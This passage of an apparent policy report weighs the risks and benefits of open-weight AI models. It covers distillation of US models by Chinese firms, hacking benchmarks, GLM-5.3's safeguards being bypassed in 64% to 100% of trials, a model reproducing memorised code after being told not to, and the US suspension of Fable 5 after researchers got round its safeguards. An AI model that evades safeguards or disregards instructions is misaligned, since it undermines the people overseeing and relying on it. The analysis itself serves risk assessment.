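Providers also have to monitor for customers who use distillation to copy the model's abilities into their own model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

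If a developer trains a model on a hosted model's answers and publishes the weights, anyone can download some of the hosted model's skill without its safeguards. Anthropic also reports that in its experiments, distillation could help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied answers contained little about those subjects. A provider that screened only for dangerous questions could therefore miss distillation that builds these abilities.

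Distillation is an ordinary technique. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, as Google does for Gemini Flash, and that academics often distil commercial models for research. The dispute is about companies that do it secretly, on a huge scale and against the provider's terms. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese developers had held 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

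On 8 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The table combines their allegations, as summarised in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), with figures from Anthropic's September report.

| Company | What the US agencies allege | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic counted |
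|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT from mid-2025 | Over 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Has run campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July 2026 |
| Z.ai | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July 2026 |
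| MiniMax | Extracted written reasoning and other training data | No total published |
| StepFun | Took reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 | Not among the companies Anthropic named |

The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that the government directed them. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers for training. It counted almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's customers in one ten-day period. If this is right, customers who thought they were giving private information only to Moonshot or DeepSeek were also giving it to Anthropic.

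China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry argued that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that Washington was applying a double standard. Chen and Li (2026) wrote in the state-run Global Times that the agencies provided no evidence (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The allegations are unusually specific, but outsiders would need the providers' logs to verify them. AsiaOne reports that in private talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete promises.

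People also disagree about how much distillation explains China's progress. According to The Next Web, the US agencies call it "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites Dean Ball of OpenAI, who doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. Ball's view is somewhat more credible because OpenAI would benefit from the opposite conclusion.

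The size of these campaigns shows how much the companies wanted the data, but not how much it improved their models. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert argues that copied answers mainly help a developer start training a model in a new subject. The developer then has to generate and filter more examples and train the model extensively with reinforcement learning, which now accounts for more of the final performance. A White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have contributed much to Moonshot's Kimi K3.

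Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether distillation could make up for having a tenth of a competitor's computing power. Patchy evidence weakly suggests that it could shrink the gap severalfold without closing it. Amodei, who wants governments to act against distillation, also says it can't let China catch up with the United States. Stopping distillation would therefore probably make open-weight models lag further behind, but it would not stop developers from improving them.

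Providers can make distillation harder without stopping it. Anthropic now shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full text. The company reports that Z.ai gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills because of the model's safeguards, but then turned to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil the Mythos models, which only vetted customers can use.

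Stronger measures could harm honest customers. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Defense One, 2026) reports that the agencies recommended better detection, sharing intelligence between companies, and changing the responses that suspected distillers receive. The Next Web notes that providers would alter the responses without telling the suspects, so a customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why and, unlike one who was openly blocked, might not know to complain.

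### What independent hosts could monitor

A cloud company that runs Kimi or GLM for its customers receives their requests, so it could monitor those requests with the same methods as Anthropic, though it would have to build or buy its own classifiers. It could also refuse to run models that someone has modified to remove their refusals. A company that only rents out computers would know who was paying and how much computing power they used, but it might never see a request.

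Hosts also have less reason to monitor than the developer of a closed model. Many sell the same models and compete on price, and some customers choose them for privacy. A customer banned by one host can use the same model through another, while one banned by Anthropic has to regain access to its service or switch models. Storing more requests also creates a privacy risk. Anthropic found that some intermediaries had saved users' conversations with Claude and sold them to AI developers.

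A developer may learn nothing about misuse of its model when another company hosts it. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that developers don't know how people use their models unless the companies running them monitor use and share what they learn. Governments also know little about this use. The House committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already common in the American economy but that much of their use is hard to track. One participant in the NIST workshops called for common security and monitoring standards across providers. Such standards could help hosts warn one another about customers they have banned, although privacy law may limit what they can share.

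## How much risk an open release adds

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor how people use them, so it has to estimate misuse beforehand. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that the release itself adds. Counting every possible harmful use would overstate this risk, because some attackers could do the same damage with an older model, a hosted one or ordinary hacking software.

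### Six steps for judging marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technologies such as web search. It proposes assessing this risk in six steps, adapted from how security engineers analyse threats. The table shows how the paper applies the steps to AI that finds flaws in software.

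| Step | What to establish | Kapoor and colleagues' answer in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do the harm, how, and with what resources | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws they can exploit |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this goes on without open models | Skilled attackers already use automated tools, some of them free |
| 3. Existing defences | How people already protect themselves | They use several layers of protection, scan their own code and pay outsiders who report flaws |
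| 4. Evidence of added risk | What changes once the model is open | Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had succeeded this way with an open model |
| 5. New defences | How well defenders can adapt | They can use the same kind of model to find and fix flaws |
| 6. Assumptions | What has to stay true for the answer to hold | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and stronger models don't tip the balance towards attackers |

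They concluded that the marginal risk was low. For fake sexual images of real people, the same steps led them to the opposite conclusion. Photoshop had existed for decades, but open image models let people with no editing skill make such pictures of a particular person. Many of the models ran on a phone or laptop, and victims had already come forward. A single verdict on whether open models are dangerous would hide this difference.

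Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different harm, and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. Those six studies couldn't show how much open models had added to the harms, though the harms may still have been large. The method itself doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

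The low rating for software was based on 2024 models and the assumptions in the last row. Models have since become far better at hacking, so the rating needs rechecking.

### Why the baseline moves

Marginal risk is the difference between a new model's risk and a baseline, so it depends on which baseline is used. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. A model gets points for each stage it completes on the way to a working attack. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out in June 2026, earned 21.4% of the points. CAISI later reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in July, earned 32%.

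Suppose another developer had a model that scored 30%. If it had published the weights in June, attackers would have gained a tool almost nine points better than any they could already download. The same release in August, after Kimi K3 came out, would have added nothing on this test.

A developer can also make a release look safer than it is by choosing too high a baseline. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2% in CAISI's tests, but CAISI ran it with Anthropic's outer safeguards switched off, and only vetted organisations could use the model. An open model that scored 50% would be less capable than Mythos Preview but still much better than anything an ordinary criminal could get.

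The most useful baseline is what a particular attacker can already use, including hosted models. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed model is safe, since people get round its safeguards too. The baseline also includes methods that don't involve AI. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that, without such a model, researchers can find many of the flaws that Mythos finds.

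### How far open models lag in hacking

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how long open models take to match the hacking skills of closed ones. It wanted to know how much time defenders have before a skill that companies now control is available in a model anyone can download for free.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test on two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a weak code. The easiest tasks suited someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, and the hardest needed an expert with at least ten years' experience. In the second, the models had to break into simulated networks with no human help. The main network imitates a company with about 20 machines. An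 attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closest closed models on the short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| Closest closed model on the simulated company | Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | Worse than Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
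| Cost of one full attempt on a network | About $46, against $85 for Opus | $1.19, against $85 for Opus |
| Cost of a short task that both models always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

AISI concluded that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind. In its unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. The gap has probably narrowed, but it is hard to say by how much, because the two ranges overlap slightly and the new one rests largely on GLM-5.2. CAISI's separate tests support the lower figure, since they also showed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in hacking skills.

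The price difference may matter as much as the lag. For the cost of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra attempts would help an attacker who can try the same thing on many targets, but they would not make up for a skill the model lacks. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, but someone running a model on their own or rented machines would pay a different amount.

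AISI's simulated networks had no security staff watching them, few defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the models would do worse against a well-defended company. But AISI did not tune its set-up to maximise the open models' performance, which probably made them look slightly weaker than they are. It also tested on fewer networks than short tasks, so it is less confident in the 7-month figure. When a model got stuck, the researchers couldn't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan.

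The lag can also change quickly. AISI warned that its results did not predict how soon an open model would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. After Z.ai released GLM-5.3, Epoch AI's Barry judged it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The gap is shorter for general ability. Raschka (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*).

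When an open model matches a closed one, the added risk depends on who could already use the closed model. The public had been able to use Opus 4.6 for four months when GLM-5.2 matched it, so GLM-5.2 mainly added a cheaper version that nobody monitors. Anthropic had never sold Mythos Preview to the public, so an open model that matched it would give most people a new ability.

### The release of GLM-5.3

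GLM-5.2 had already worried some security researchers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the model cost roughly half as much to run as the American models it rivalled. CAISI found that it refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of 10 tasks that involved building an attack step by step with no stated malicious purpose.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained it to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened the safeguards. During that time, only selected security partners could use it. Reuters' Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai also planned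 to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded three days later by warning about open models whose hacking skills are close to the best. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that after the two weeks of tests with partners, Z.ai published the model's 320 billion weights under the permissive MIT licence. From then on, Z.ai could verify the users of its own service but not the people who downloaded the model.

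The table puts Z.ai's ExploitBench results beside CAISI's. The two organisations may have run the test differently, so small differences mean little.

| Model | Who could use it | Score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone, by download | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone, by download | 32% | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The public, with safeguards | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards | 40.7% | CAISI |
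| GLM-5.3 | Anyone, by download | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Vetted organisations | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Vetted organisations | 78.0% | Z.ai |

If these figures are roughly comparable, GLM-5.3 raised the top score among downloadable models by about 22 points within weeks. It was still well behind the best restricted model. In another of Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247.

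### What outside testers found

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives figures from Anthropic's direct comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a gap small enough to be chance. These rates are far below the scores in the table because Anthropic counted only complete attacks, whereas the benchmark's usual score also gives credit for partial progress.

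On a second set of 100 tasks using open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had scored zero, so Anthropic saw taking full control as a threshold that open models had crossed. An Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day. The model found several previously unknown flaws and built a working attack from them, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention.

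Anthropic then tested the safeguards and found that simple methods bypassed them in 64% to 100% of trials, depending on the test (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The same methods never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Z.ai's two weeks of extra work evidently left the published model easy to misuse. Better refusals would have delayed a determined attacker only briefly. Vonk estimates that removing a model's refusals costs about $1,200.

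The security company Irregular got more modest results. It gave the published model 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which an attacker must choose a route through a network, carry out a series of dependent steps and recover from mistakes. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. The company had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, a closed model released eight months before GLM-5.3.

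Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. In a separate test, its researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on code memorized from training. Memorized code can help a model spot a change to the original program but not a flaw that was always there, so tests with planted flaws may exaggerate how well a model finds unknown ones. The model also repeatedly reproduced memorized code after Irregular told it not to, so a company that uses GLM-5.3 for defence should check that it follows instructions before letting it work unsupervised.

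All these testers have interests in the result. Z.ai sells access to its models and wants them to look capable. Anthropic sells competing closed models, and it had restricted Mythos Preview partly because it predicted that others would soon match it. Evidence that GLM-5.3 is dangerous supports that decision and Anthropic's case for mandatory testing. Both companies gain if people think GLM-5.3 is very good at hacking, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, even though they are rivals. CAISI belongs to a government that sees Chinese AI as a strategic rival, and Irregular benefits when companies worry about AI attacks. The Japanese institute has less obvious reasons to exaggerate, and its finding supports the same conclusion. Together, the tests make it very likely that GLM-5.3 was a large advance for open models. How often it would succeed against a defended target is much less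 certain, because none of the testers attacked one.

### Evidence from real attacks

If open models with these skills are as dangerous as some people feared, they should eventually cause visible damage outside the laboratory. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects argued on 6 October that no such damage had appeared. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month, and nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (summarised in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thought the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He expected that such a leak would have led to more attacks, but only by speeding up an existing problem.

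Later that month, companies disclosed a run of critical flaws in widely used software, including the programming platform GitLab, and people began to call it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He wrote that "fine" was a poor word for a period when the whole software industry would have to change how it works, at great expense. Interconnects had signed the open letter in favour of open weights, so his doubts are stronger evidence than his original claim.

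By the end of October, Lambert had also noticed more reports of hacks. The Wall Street Journal had described the specialists who respond to break-ins as strained, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert thought the Binance case was weak evidence of new harm, because thieves have been robbing cryptocurrency companies for years.

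Lambert had broadly expected more attacks if a model like Mythos Preview became public. It is unclear how much damage those attacks do, and the number of disclosed flaws doesn't measure it. A disclosed flaw may even be good news, since it often means a defender found it first.

Lambert's observation that nobody had blamed GLM-5.3 for a serious attack is weak evidence that none had happened. Victims can rarely tell which model an intruder used, and a model running on the intruder's own machine leaves no records with a provider. Break-ins can also go unnoticed for months, and Lambert's observation covered only five weeks.

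The October uptick in reported hacks followed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, but that doesn't show that the weights caused it. Attackers also misuse hosted models, sometimes with stolen access. As an invented example, suppose open models played a part in 100 attacks in a month. If 70 of the attackers would otherwise have used stolen access to a hosted model or an older open model with the same success, the newest release added only 30 attacks. If providers then cut off most of the stolen access, fewer attackers would have that alternative and the release would account for more of the harm.

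Investigators could get closer to an answer by recording which model the attackers used whenever they seize a criminal's machines or recover a log. Even a few hundred such cases would show whether criminals mostly use the newest open models, older open models or stolen access to the best closed ones.

### Attackers and defenders in software

Supporters of open weights argue that defenders gain more than attackers when both have the same model. They have good reasons to think so in software, where a company can scan its own code before selling the product and knows that code better than an outsider does. Kapoor and colleagues add that defenders can use a model to watch their own systems for signs of an attack faster than any human team could.

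Open models also let defenders do this work if they can't get vetted access to a leading closed model or can't pay for one. Z.ai released a scanning service called OpenVuln alongside GLM-5.3, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). The company says the model found 2,436 flaws in 269 real projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some that dated back about 40 years. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) repeats the figures. Attackers could also have found any of these flaws.

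But attackers need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals would gain more from help throughout an attack than from finding flaws, because no single task holds most groups back. A capable model on their own machines could help with many tasks, from the first break-in to spreading through a victim's network, while a few people supervise.

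Publishing a security fix can help attackers, because it reveals the flaw before everyone has installed the fix. Security specialists call the time between a fix's publication and its installation the patch gap. Attackers have long known about it, but exploiting it took expertise and time. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026), Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee tested whether GLM-5.3 could do the work alone. In a sealed environment, the model turned published fixes into working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each.

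$1,000 is very little for a criminal group to spend on attacking Firefox, which has more than 200 million users. Lambert points out that an attacker would still need to lure people to a harmful web page before the update reached them. Epoch's researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) think a stronger model or better instructions might succeed, as they write in *The Epoch Brief*. They expect such attacks to increase and note that phones and home routers have patch gaps too.

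The benefit of openness therefore depends on how quickly a defender can update. A browser maker can respond to Lee's result by shortening the time between publishing a fix and sending it to users, most of whom will get it automatically. A hospital may run a scanner whose software nobody has updated for years. Both can use an open model to find flaws, but only the browser maker can fix them quickly. Maintainers have made slow progress on the flaws from Project Glasswing, which suggests that much of the world's software is also slow to be fixed.

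Over several years, defenders may well benefit more than attackers, because each flaw they fix stays fixed and new programs can be scanned before anyone uses them. The months just after an open release are the dangerous period. Lawfare argues that governments can't keep such models from criminals and should focus on tightening security in government and business. Even if that is right, a lag of roughly half a year still gives defenders with vetted access the advantage that Kapoor and colleagues assumed in 2024.

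### Attackers and defenders in biology

The argument that openness favours defenders is much weaker in biology because, as Dario Amodei argues, a defence could take years. A vaccine researcher and an attacker could use the same model, but AI can speed up vaccine design more easily than the trials, manufacturing and distribution that follow.

It is less clear how much open models add to the danger now. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. They also suggest that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker still has to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work. But those studies tested models now several generations old. Later models can also help plan experiments and work out why one failed, which a search engine can't do,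 so the studies are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

There are fewer outside tests of open models' biological abilities than of their hacking abilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, and a detailed wrong answer could set an attacker back. AISI warns that the 4-to-7-month lag it reports for open models applies only to hacking, so it does not show that they are equally close behind in biology.

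Real-world evidence is also less useful for judging biological risk than hacking risk. Criminals attack computers every day, so investigators can watch for changes in the number or type of attacks. Biological attacks are so rare that years without one would be consistent with either a low or a serious risk. If a developer underestimates the risk of publishing a hacking model, they will probably see the damage build up, and later developers can be more careful. With a biology model, the first sign of such a mistake might be an outbreak.

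Developers therefore need stronger evidence of safety before they release a model with advanced biological skills than before they release a hacking model, even if the biological model adds no more to what people can already do. A six-month delay would be too short to produce a vaccine, but governments could use it for defences that don't depend on knowing the virus in advance, such as requiring synthetic DNA companies to check their orders.

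## Who can use each kind of access in lower-income countries

Few people in lower-income countries can run a capable model themselves. Most can reach AI only through an app or service that somebody else has built. Supporters of open weights expect people in these countries to gain a great deal from free downloads, which would be a reason to accept some added risk, but what they gain depends largely on who hosts the model and at what price.

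### Barriers at each tier

An app is the easiest tier to reach, but it still requires electricity, a phone or computer, an internet connection and a language the model handles well. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people, half the world, lack the basics needed to use AI. Many chatbots have free versions, but the paid ones are expensive relative to local wages. A $20 monthly subscription comes to $240 a year, nearly a quarter of the average income in a country where that average is $1,000 a year.

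A clinic that wants to build on an API also needs a way to pay. Providers usually bill in dollars to an international card, and an organisation that keeps its money in a mobile phone account may not have one. It could buy through a reseller, but providers sometimes ban resellers, which would cut off all of a reseller's customers at once. Providers also exclude some countries. American companies don't offer their chatbots in Iran or North Korea, for example. People in those countries can get open weights more easily than an account, but they still need a machine to run them on.

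Hosted fine-tuning would suit an organisation that has good training examples in a local language but no powerful computers. OpenAI's decision to close its fine-tuning service is a bigger loss for such an organisation than for a company that can retrain an open model in its own data centre. Services such as Tinker are a partial substitute, but the customer has to write the training program.

Hardware limits who can run open-weight models. Some run on a personal device, as Hedlin notes, but those that rival the best closed models do not. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, took first place from Fable 5 on a popular coding leaderboard within a day of its release. A rural clinic could run a model a thousandth the size of Kimi K3 on a laptop, but not through a long power cut.

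Running and retraining the largest models also takes skilled engineers. Tse and colleagues treat this as a partial protection against misuse, because it limits the risk mostly to attackers with plenty of money and expertise. It also keeps out legitimate users who lack those resources, such as a university in Malawi.

Language limits use at every tier. Microsoft found lower adoption in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages that are rare in training data, even after adjusting for national income and internet access. Other differences, such as schooling, may explain part of the gap. But in early 2026 use grew fastest in South Korea, Thailand and Japan, which Microsoft attributes partly to better performance in Asian languages. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights help because local teams can fine-tune a model for a language that commercial developers might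 neglect. Those teams still need enough good text in the language, and many African languages have little of it online.

### How many people use AI, and which models

The gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries is growing. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) estimates that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North used AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. The figures for the second half of 2025 were 24.7% and 14.1%, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), so the gap widened from 10.6 to 12.1 percentage points. Use varies widely within the Global South. IT-Online reported a rate of 23.1% in South Africa, while Bengio and colleagues thought in February that use probably remained below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

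*Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) explains how Microsoft makes these estimates. The company uses data from its own software to estimate the share of computer users who use AI tools, then adjusts for how many people in each country have a computer and how phone use compares with computer use. The result depends heavily on this adjustment where most people go online only by phone, so the estimates are least reliable for the poorest countries. They would also probably miss a farmer who texts questions to an advice line without knowing that a language model writes the answers.

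The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page groups countries by income and shows a much wider gap. In May 2025, internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries, 8 times as often as those in lower-middle-income countries and 3 times as often as those in upper-middle-income ones. Because the comparison covers only internet users, a lack of internet access can't explain the gap. But the bank used website traffic, which leaves out phone apps and services that use ChatGPT's models through an API. The figures are also a year and a half old and cover only one chatbot.

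ChatGPT still has many users in South Asia and Latin America. Middle-income countries produced more than 40% of its traffic in mid-2025, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). These countries have such large populations that even low rates of use produce a lot of traffic.

Chinese models seem to have done best in Africa. The Decoder, summarising Microsoft's figures for late 2025, reports that use of DeepSeek was two to four times higher there than elsewhere. This is only a ratio, so the number of African users could still be small. It is also weak evidence about the use of open weights, because people who use DeepSeek's chatbot are using a hosted model on the company's servers and have no more control over it than ChatGPT users have over ChatGPT. The published figures probably undercount use that depends on open weights,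 since a Kenyan business that runs Qwen on its own machine would hardly show up in telemetry or website traffic.

### What one service would cost

Suppose a group of clinics runs an assistant that answers patients' text messages. Each message uses 1,000 tokens of input (the standing instructions, a page of treatment guidelines and the question) and 200 tokens of output. The clinics could pay for it in four ways:

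- **A leading closed model.** Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, or 1.6 cents a message.
- **An average closed model.** Nagle and Yue's 2025 average of $1.86 per million tokens gives about 0.22 cents a message.
- **An open-weight model run by an outside host.** Their average of 23 cents per million tokens gives about 0.03 cents a message.
- **An open-weight model on rented hardware.** One Nvidia H200 chip, at an assumed $4 an hour, costs $2,920 a month however many messages arrive. It can hold a medium-sized model but nothing close to Kimi K3.

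| Messages a month | Fable 5.2 | Average closed model | Open model, outside host | Open model, rented chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $160 | $22 | $3 | $2,920 |
| 300,000 | $4,800 | $670 | $83 | $2,920 |
| 2 million | $32,000 | $4,464 | $552 | $2,920 |
| 15 million | $240,000 | $33,480 | $4,140 | $2,920, if one chip can keep up |

The rented chip becomes cheaper than Fable 5.2 at about 183,000 messages a month, cheaper than the average closed model at about 1.3 million, and cheaper than the outside host only at about 10.6 million. That last figure is an average of four messages a second around the clock, but patients mostly write during the day. If the clinics needed a second chip for the busy hours, the break-even point with the outside host would double to about 21 million. The clinics would also have to pay someone to keep the system running.

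The two averages are more than a year old, and the price of any one model can be far from them. But closed models would have to become about eight times cheaper relative to open ones before the average closed model cost as little as an open model run by an outside host. For a small organisation in a poor country, paying somebody else to run an open model is usually the cheapest option. Renting a chip makes sense mainly if the organisation needs to control where patients' messages go or wants to run a version it has trained itself.

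Even the average closed model costs only $22 a month for 10,000 messages. A clinic running a service this small should choose whichever model gives the safest answers in its patients' language, because a programmer's time will cost far more than the tokens. The price difference matters much more to a health ministry that wants to serve a whole country.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

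Users of hosted models also risk losing access if a government orders the provider to cut them off. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

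The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models found the same flaws, and that all the models it tested could write the same demonstration code. One of these was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's family of open-weight models, which the order did not affect. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests were right, attackers could still use other models to do the same things after the order took a model away from customers worldwide.

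On 26 June, the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government. A security team in a lower-income country could therefore pass Anthropic's vetting and still need the US government's approval.

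*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. It also offered officials earlier access to important new models to test before release. A new classifier blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests, so the model customers got back was slightly more restrictive.

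The suspension shows that one government can cut off the whole world from a hosted model within hours, without having to explain its reasons to the people affected. It is weaker evidence that ordinary services abroad would have stopped working, because few organisations can have come to rely on Fable 5 in the three days it had been on sale. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so a clinic using one of them would not have been affected. An order covering all of a company's models, or several companies, would have done far more damage.

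Many observers expected the order to push other countries towards Chinese models. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that it helped Chinese developers and revealed a "kill switch" for American AI. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), the analyst Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would prefer Chinese open-weight models, "at least on the margin". Some companies saw a selling point. According to Lawfare, the Japanese lab Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". These predictions and advertisements don't show how many customers switched to other models.

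### Dependence on the supplier of open weights

A country that switches to downloaded models escapes one kind of dependence but may take on others. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares China's open models with the telephone networks that Chinese companies built in poorer countries. In 2006, the equipment maker ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit for a national network, without asking it to liberalise its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia became so reliant on ZTE that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power.

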